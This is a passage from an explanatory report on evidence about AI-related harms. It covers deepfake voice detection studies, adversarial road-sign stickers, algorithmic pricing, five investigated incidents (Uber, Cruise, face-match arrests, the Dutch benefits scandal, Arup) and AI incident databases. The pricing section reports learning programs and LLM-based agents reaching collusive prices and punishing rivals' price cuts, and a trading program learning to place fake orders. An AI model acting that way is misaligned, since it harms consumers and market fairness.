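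Screening also works only where suppliers do it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that it does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers in signing FAI's open letter for compulsory screening, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

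### Cloned voices and faces

In a typical impersonation experiment, people hear a voice or see a face and judge whether it is real. About half of the examples are fake, so guessing would be right about half the time. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite an analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, who were right 55.5% of the time overall and 62% for audio.

Voice clones of real people are harder to detect than voices invented by software. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 human voices to two groups of 50 listeners. One group heard them mixed with invented voices and judged 41% of the invented voices to be human. The other group heard them mixed with clones of the same 40 people and judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human.

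Lavan and colleagues measured the listeners' ability with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer "human":

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of fakes called human)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the average answers about clones, this gives z(0.62) − z(0.58) = 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10. A person who could not hear any difference would score zero, and the group's score did not differ significantly from zero.

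*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both voices and faces. They correctly identified 54.0% of the voices and 65.5% of the faces as real or AI-generated. Skill at one task did not reliably predict skill at the other, and participants' confidence about a voice did not predict whether they were right. Ivory and colleagues used the same recordings as Lavan and colleagues, so their voice result is not independent confirmation of the earlier result for clones. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and other noises from both the real and the fake recordings, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise.

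Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, left mouth clicks and "ums" in their recordings. Every listener correctly classified six of the recordings, all of them real voices in which these sounds were audible. Even so, the 300 listeners recognised only 60.8% of the clones as AI.

| Trial | Material | People | Real ones called real | Fakes called fake |
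|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 300 | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 50 | 62% | 42% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 172 | 56% | 51% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | 172 | 74% | 57% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices from 138 AI systems | 1,768 | 64% | 71% |

A father who answers the phone is more likely to wonder whether the caller is his daughter than whether it is a machine. Barrington and colleagues tested a similar judgment with another 304 people, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. They matched a clone with its original about 80% of the time, whereas the typical participant confused two different but similar people in only 11% of pairs. All the speakers were strangers, so we can't tell from this trial how well a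 parent would do, since a parent knows the voice much better but may also be frightened and half awake.

The largest of these trials suggests that people have become suspicious of real speech. Müller and Choong ran an online game in 2026 and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that the main danger may be the loss of trust in genuine audio.

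The public may not have changed this much. Some of the real recordings in the 2026 game came from collections that did not exist in 2021. The fakes were also better, and better fakes can by themselves make real voices seem less real. Lavan and colleagues saw this within a single month, when listeners accepted 81% of the human recordings if the fakes were invented voices, but only 62% of the same recordings if the fakes were clones. The game's players had also chosen to try spotting deepfakes, and they leaned towards answering "fake", whereas participants in the other trials in the table leaned towards "real".

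How well people detect audio fakes also depends on which system made them. In the game, players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 75.4% of those from one older family of models. Scammers would presumably use the more convincing fakes, so the average overstates how often people would catch them.

Only one of the recent trials put AI voices into scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had two people and two artificial voices read openings modelled on common scam calls about bank accounts, taxes and prizes. Listeners correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 22 listeners and four voices, the study was too small to show much about people in general. Because all 16 clips were scams, a listener who mistook an AI for a human was marked wrong but could still have avoided the fraud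 in a real call by hanging up.

Real calls also differ from the trials in that hardly any are fake. If one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, a listener as accurate as the game's players would have a 71% chance of catching it, but would also wrongly flag about 359 of the 999 genuine calls. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time. If it erred on 5% of genuine calls, it would still raise about 50 false alarms, and detectors tend to do worse on fakes from unfamiliar systems. Hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number works better than judging by ear or using software, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the clone.

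### Altered road signs

The cameras in cars can be fooled too, sometimes by changes that a human driver would ignore. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every picture taken from a stationary position and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

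The researchers used their own classifier and knew exactly how it worked, so they could calculate where the stickers should go. They also gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. The classifier did not control the car that carried the camera, so the experiment did not show that any vehicle would have driven through the junction.

Later experiments tested commercial cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road surface to lead a Tesla on Autopilot into the oncoming lane. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and started to speed up before the driver braked. A newer version of the camera did not make this mistake.

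In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested a range of published attacks on commercial sign-reading systems. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggest. A likely reason is that many cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they pass its location. An attack like that of Eykholt and colleagues, which failed in about one frame in seven, could give such a car several chances to read the sign correctly. By contrast, an attacker who makes the car detect a sign that isn't there may need to fool it only briefly.

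Few attackers are likely to go to this trouble anyway. Researchers compute gradients to find the most damaging small change to an input. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, examined 100 phishing pages that a security company's machine-learning detector had struggled to classify. The criminals had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The sample came from only one security company, and subtle attacks are harder to notice afterwards. But the finding fits what has happened on the roads, where the activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis with traffic cones. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can steal the stop sign, which would also endanger human drivers.

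### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs can arrive at high prices by themselves in a simulated market. Competition law can punish two shopkeepers for forming a cartel if they agree to keep their prices high, but it has more difficulty if each of them buys a pricing program and the programs do this without them.

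In their basic set-up, two programs sold competing products and chose among 15 prices in every round. Each remembered only the two prices from the round before, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price, a program kept an estimate of its long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all. It started by trying prices at random and gradually came to prefer those with the highest estimates. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

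new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The formula has no term for the rival's interests, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers expressed the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (profit reached − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

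Suppose two ice-cream kiosks would each earn £100 a day if they competed fully and £200 if they acted as a single monopolist. If each earns £185, the profit gain is 85%, because each earns £85 of the £100 difference between competition and monopoly. In the simulations, the gain was typically between 70% and 90%. It fell as more sellers joined, but was still 56% with four.

The programs might have charged high prices because they had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back. The programs had learned to punish a price cut, which is how human cartels discourage their members from undercutting each other.

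Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take more than 2,300 years at one round a day or about 19 months at one a minute. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rivals behave. General-purpose models seem to avoid this delay. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on such models reached high prices in runs of only 300 rounds.

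Similar behaviour appears in simulated financial markets. The trading program that learned to place fake orders in an experiment described by King and colleagues found the trick by trying different actions, and repeated it because it was profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found two ways in which trading programs could share high profits. When there was little random trading in the market, the programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, much as Calvano's did. When there was a lot of random trading, they all learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid trading aggressively, and never tried it often enough to discover that it was profitable. The second route, which the three economists call "artificial stupidity", requires no punishment or strategy, so looking for signs of retaliation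 would miss some of the harm.

German petrol stations offered a rare chance to test the laboratory result in a real market. They have to report their price changes to the authorities, so very detailed data are available, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied the software's effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began, for instance, adjusting prices more often or reacting faster to rivals.

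Margins did not rise when a station with no competitor nearby adopted the software, or when only one of two stations did. Where both adopted it, margins rose by about 28%, which would be a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it.

Better price-setting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because a station without rivals should then have gained too. The delay suggests that the programs were learning. Stations might also have bought the software where they expected margins to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues tried to rule this out by using decisions at each brand's head office to predict which stations would adopt it. The main gap is that they never saw the code. Two neighbouring stations may have used the same supplier, whose program could have been designed to avoid price wars, and drivers would also have paid more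 in that case.

### Why feasible harms differ in frequency

An experiment estimates how often an attempt succeeds under set conditions. The number of harmful events also depends on the defences those attempts meet and on how many people make them, which in turn depends on motive, cost and skill.

These conditions help explain why the pricing result also appeared outside the laboratory. A petrol station owner always has a motive to earn more, while an attacker who puts tape on a stop sign has little to gain by comparison. The owner can buy the pricing software without understanding it, no one is in a position to block the sale, and every price change is another attempt.

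One commercial voice-cloning service costs $5 a month, according to Barrington and colleagues, and a swindler who can make hundreds of calls needs only a few to succeed. The experiments may underestimate how often cloned voices fool people, because participants were listening for fakes and most people who answer the phone are not. The experiments also don't measure how many such calls are made, so that number has to come from crime records and surveys of victims.

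Few people should attempt to make a toxin, because it takes both a rare motive and rare skill, but a single success could kill a great many people. The rarity of attempts also makes it hard to judge the defences from experience, since years without an attack could mean either that DNA screening works or that nobody has tried to get past it.

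## Investigations of single accidents, errors and frauds

Investigators use vehicle logs, internal messages and court papers to find out why a harm occurred, whereas experimenters choose their conditions and count what happens. Five well-known cases show how much investigators can learn this way and how differently AI can contribute to harm. In one, a car's software failed to work out where a pedestrian was going, while in another, a deepfake worked as its makers intended.

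### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

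| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
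| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept losing the record of her steady movement across the road, which anyone watching for those five seconds would have noticed. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking something it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

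The late braking was a design decision. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they programmed a one-second pause whenever avoiding a collision seemed to require very hard braking. This meant a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt onset. During the pause, the system checked the hazard, and the driver, who got no warning, was supposed to take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently.

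The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what this rule cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Had it braked at 7 m/s² from that instant:

impact speed = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

The car hit her at 39 mph. The estimate of 18 mph is optimistic because real brakes take a moment to build up force, but the car could have lost much of its speed even after it was too late to stop.

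The Volvo had a factory-installed emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during self-driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

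The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log showed no such activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment three years later and received three years' supervised probation.

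Uber had reason to expect that pedestrians would cross mid-block and that its drivers would be distracted. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its drivers to watch for people crossing mid-block. Its managers seldom reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones in the 11 months to February 2018. In autumn 2017, the company cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

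### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to analyse the crash. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of the engineering blacked out.

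Exponent found that the woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi would have had to start braking at that moment to miss her, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. The taxi braked 0.25 seconds before contact and struck her at about 19 mph.

The taxi's next move was a separate failure. The software had lost track of where she was and wrongly concluded that something had hit the taxi's side. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. One of its cameras had her legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because one wheel was turning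 differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Nobody was in the taxi to make that check, so the human failures came afterwards. At 3:45 the next morning, a senior engineer wrote in Cruise's internal chat that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with officials began. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan.

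In those meetings Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions. A company lawyer preparing for the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, called the taxi's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody mentioned it to the regulator. The video kept freezing over a home internet connection, and the presenter paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed. Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video a few hours later, and Cruise also showed the dragging to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Its press team kept telling journalists that the taxi had come to "a complete stop immediately", even after senior members of the team knew that it had moved again.

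The first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the people who approved it, including the lawyer who had called the dragging the biggest issue, did not add it. For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, especially of the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, meaning no news of her condition, and the paralegal wrote that there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to. By then California had suspended Cruise's permit, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging.

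The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's taxis kept driving in San Francisco for another three weeks.

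Accounts of the company's intentions conflict. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise deliberately tried to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and meet conditions for three years in return for deferred prosecution, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to the San Francisco radio station KSFO.

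The admission deserves more weight on this point than the law firm's account, because the firm was working for the companies under investigation and did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), who writes on the law of automated driving, also noticed that the firm documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Whether it was a cover-up or a muddle, Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more harm than the crash itself might have. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and cut almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

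### Wrongful arrests after false face matches

In June 2021, military police at a base checkpoint found Maryland warrants for the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler, in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* (April 2026), trace the warrants to a fraud at a bank, where someone had impersonated customers at branches in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator emailed a security camera picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph.

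The match became more convincing as it was passed along. The investigator told police in the first county that the identification came from face-recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that the bank had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, and they ignored a different name on a fraudulent cheque. They did not tell the court about the software when they applied for warrants. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, so the police may dispute parts of this account.

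The detectives were right that the two women looked alike, and this is exactly why their comparison was worth so little. Suppose a police force searches for a suspect among 8 million photographs, using software that wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The expected number of innocent matches is:

8,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8

The same software, with the same accuracy, gives very different results on smaller collections:

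| Photographs searched | Expected innocent matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 8 million | 8 | over 99.9% |

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the culprit is among the 8 million, and that the software finds the culprit in 90% of those cases. On average, a search returns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 correct matches alongside the eight innocent ones. A detective who picked a match at random would have the right person about 6% of the time (0.54 ÷ 8.54). The top match should do better than a random one if the culprit is in the collection. If the culprit is not in it, every match is wrong, and the top one is the closest lookalike among 8 million people.

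These figures are invented, and error rates vary with the software, the quality of the picture and the people in it. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old. But the arithmetic shows how an accurate program can produce a persuasive mistake, and why a match score is easy to misread. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, over an incident in a city he had never visited. The software had returned a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Such a score measures how similar the two pictures are to the software, and does not mean there is a 93% chance that they show the same person.

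Asking a witness doesn't necessarily expose a false face match. If police put the person the software picked out in a line-up with people who look less like the culprit, the witness will tend to choose that person too, because of the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Under a legal settlement, Detroit's police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

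In 2024, the ACLU knew of at least seven such arrests. It knew of 14 in April 2026 and 15 by June, when it published *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. New York's police deny having made any false arrests from face matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, but the ACLU's list includes a man they arrested in April 2025.

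The count of fifteen includes only people who found out what had happened to them and made it public. The AI Incident Database, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, records that Miami's police ran about 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that the software had played a part. Most of those arrested may well have been guilty, but an innocent person among them would have had little chance of being counted.

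### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials used a risk-scoring program to help decide which parents to investigate, and a harsh reading of the law then ruined many of those parents. The tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on correct and incorrect past applications to give each new application a risk score. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores.

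One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax office did not need the information for that purpose, and it later fined the office €2.75 million. Amnesty International added in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials who did the manual checks never learned why an application had scored highly. This made it hard for them to notice when the model was wrong.

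A high score harmed parents only through what followed. Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards a childcare bill of €12,000 and had to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,700, the tax office would demand the whole €10,000 back rather than a few hundred euros. It did this for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The office also refused affordable repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and it often based the accusation on little more than the size of the debt.

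The model played no part in many families' troubles. A special anti-fraud team targeted whole childcare agencies, and in 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used a single agency in Eindhoven, before establishing that any of them had done anything wrong. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider scandal. Not all of them were harmed by an algorithm, although writers on AI often use the figure as if they were. The model made some parents much more likely to be investigated, but the severe consequences of an investigation resulted from decisions by officials, legislators and judges.

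The Dutch tax office had been warned about its treatment of the Eindhoven families. In March 2017, one of its own lawyers advised in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised their treatment that August, but the memo became public only in autumn 2020. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

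### The deepfake meeting at Arup

The fraud against Arup, which cost the engineering firm about $25 million, is the least well documented of the five. No investigator has published a full report, so the available account comes from Hong Kong police briefings and a few company statements.

In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but was then invited to a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Reassured, the employee sent a total of HK$200 million to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. The employee discovered the fraud about a week later, after checking with head office.

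The police believed that the fraudsters had made the fake colleagues in advance from public video and audio. The figures reportedly gave instructions but hardly interacted with the employee, and the call then ended abruptly. If this is correct, the technology was less impressive than the headlines suggested, because the deepfakes only had to give orders to someone used to taking them, without holding a conversation.

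The weak point was the way Arup confirmed payments. Its computer systems did not fail, and the company said that nobody had broken into them. The employee was right to be suspicious and to want confirmation, but the fraudsters supplied that confirmation themselves. A call to the chief financial officer's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud. Arup has said little publicly about who else had to approve such transfers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the employee bypassed a rule or followed a bad one.

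### Old hazards and borrowed checks

| Case | Weakness people already knew about | Human check that failed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Pedestrians crossing mid-block; drivers using phones | Safety driver | Uber halted tests the next day and gave investigators its data |
| Cruise | None established | Lawyers' review of the crash reports | Dragging missing from written reports for a month |
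| Kimberlee Williams | Face matches are only leads | Detectives' comparison of photographs | Public nearly five years after her arrest |
| Dutch benefits | Unfair treatment, noted by a staff lawyer in 2017 | Manual review of high scores | Lawyer's memo hidden for more than three years |
| Arup | Payment requests from fake bosses | Video call with "colleagues" | Arup confirmed it was the victim after about four months |

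Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations usually know about a hazard before it causes a disaster, and four of the five cases fit this pattern. The Cruise case is closer to the accidents Perrow described, in which small faults combine in unexpected ways. A collision between two other parties, a misjudged point of impact and a map error together caused the dragging. Cruise's engineers may have known about one or more of these weaknesses, but Quinn Emanuel's report cannot settle the question because its remit did not cover the safety of the cars.

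In every case except Cruise's, a person was in a position to prevent the harm but had little chance of catching the mistake. Uber asked its driver to watch a system that nearly always worked. In Maryland and Hong Kong, the checks depended on what they were meant to verify. The Maryland detectives looked for a resemblance in a face that software had selected for its resemblance, and the Hong Kong employee sought reassurance from the people who had sent the message. A second detective or a longer call would not have helped much, but checking an alibi or calling a number from the company directory would have, because those checks did not depend on the software or the fraudsters.

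Good logs let investigators establish in great detail how an accident happened, and sometimes test that explanation. After the Tempe crash, Uber reran the events with revised software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is strong evidence that the faults investigators had identified were the ones that kept the car from braking in time, although Uber ran the test itself.

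Responsibility is harder to settle because investigators have different purposes. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. It looked for ways to prevent another crash, and much of what it found concerned Uber's management. Prosecutors, who were looking for a crime, charged the driver but not the company. Both may have been right on their own terms, but someone who read only the court record would learn very little about the software.

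Even a perfect reconstruction of a single case cannot show how often such harm occurs. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Neither that list nor the Tempe report gives a crash rate, which would require the total miles the fleet drove. The Arup case shows that fraudsters can steal $25 million using a deepfake meeting, but not what share of fraud losses involves deepfakes.

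Famous cases are also not a fair sample of the rest. These five became known because somebody was killed or seriously injured, a government fell, the sum involved was enormous or a campaigning organisation took up the case. Nobody wrote reports on the near misses, such as when a safety driver looked up in time or an employee rang head office before paying. Some researchers want a permanent body to investigate AI incidents, which could choose its cases for what they might teach. For now, an unusual failure at a well-known company is far more likely to be thoroughly investigated than a common one that leaves no log, such as a false match that sends an innocent person to jail without anyone mentioning the software.

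## Databases built from news reports

Three public databases try to collect every AI incident that reaches the news, including the many that no one will ever investigate. Claims that harm from AI is growing often rely on these databases. But in 2026 one held about 1,500 incidents and another more than 9,000, mostly because their criteria for including incidents differ.

### How an event becomes an entry

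The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and human editors. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it listed 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from just 123 named people. Most of these volunteers read an article about something going wrong and pass it on, though some set up alerts or search for cases. An editor then decides whether the article describes a new incident or belongs with one already listed. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, so an incident can be a near miss or an unproven allegation.

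AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also chooses its entries by hand. Its name covers software simpler than AI, and disputes as well as incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two hand-built databases and found 2,872 separate incidents since 2016. In September 2026, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1697. Even if that database uses every number up to 1697, AIAAIC must have supplied at least 1,175 incidents that it lacked.

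The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news platform supplies groups of articles that seem to cover the same AI-related event, and a language model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. Near misses count as hazards under the OECD's definitions.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Volunteers, then editors | Editors | Software |
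| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Harm involving AI; hazards listed separately |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | At least 1,175 not in the AI Incident Database | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

### Why the totals differ so much

Part of the OECD monitor's lead comes from counting the same event more than once. Its software groups articles within a moving window of four days, so a story that returns to the news later can become a new entry. The death of Elaine Herzberg made news at least four times over five years: after the crash, the investigators' report, the charge against the safety driver and her guilty plea. The software could list four incidents where a human editor would list one. Long gaps are common. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap between the start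 of a harm and the date in the database was 117 days. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the monitor also picks up some articles about general trends or possible weaknesses rather than single events.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases to compare company filings with recorded harm. They first joined records that shared an article or an identifier, then used a language model to remove OECD events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Next, they grouped records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and used the model to identify which ones described the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

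Some of the 6,129 incidents are probably duplicates, so human editors may have missed less than two-thirds of the total. The model had instructions to keep records separate when unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. But the cleaning had removed or absorbed at least 3,000 of the 9,218 incidents the monitor listed before the merger. Many of the remaining incidents probably appeared in news reports that no volunteer read or sent in.

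The best-known yearly figures are much smaller. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Williams and Scurrell take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. They may be right, but the count would also have risen if people had used AI more without it becoming more dangerous, or if journalists had grown more interested in it.

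The totals for past years also rise as older cases are added. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose colleagues arrested him in 2022 for tracking his estranged wife with licence-plate cameras. A comparison made soon after a year ends may therefore understate that year's increase.

### Crime, accidents and kinds of system

None of the three databases sorts its entries into crimes, accidents and harm by machines acting on their own. The nearest thing is a set of 24 risk types, in seven groups, that Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model assign to the 9,001 merged incidents. On a sample of 100, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.92. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.)

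The model classified 3,828 incidents, or 43%, as malicious actors and misuse. This share is only a rough measure of crime because the group includes scams, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, but also propaganda, mass surveillance and the use of weapons, which may be legal where they happen. The model classified another 13% as failures of the AI system itself. Accidents and errors must make up more than that, because false information, biased decisions and excessive trust in software are counted separately.

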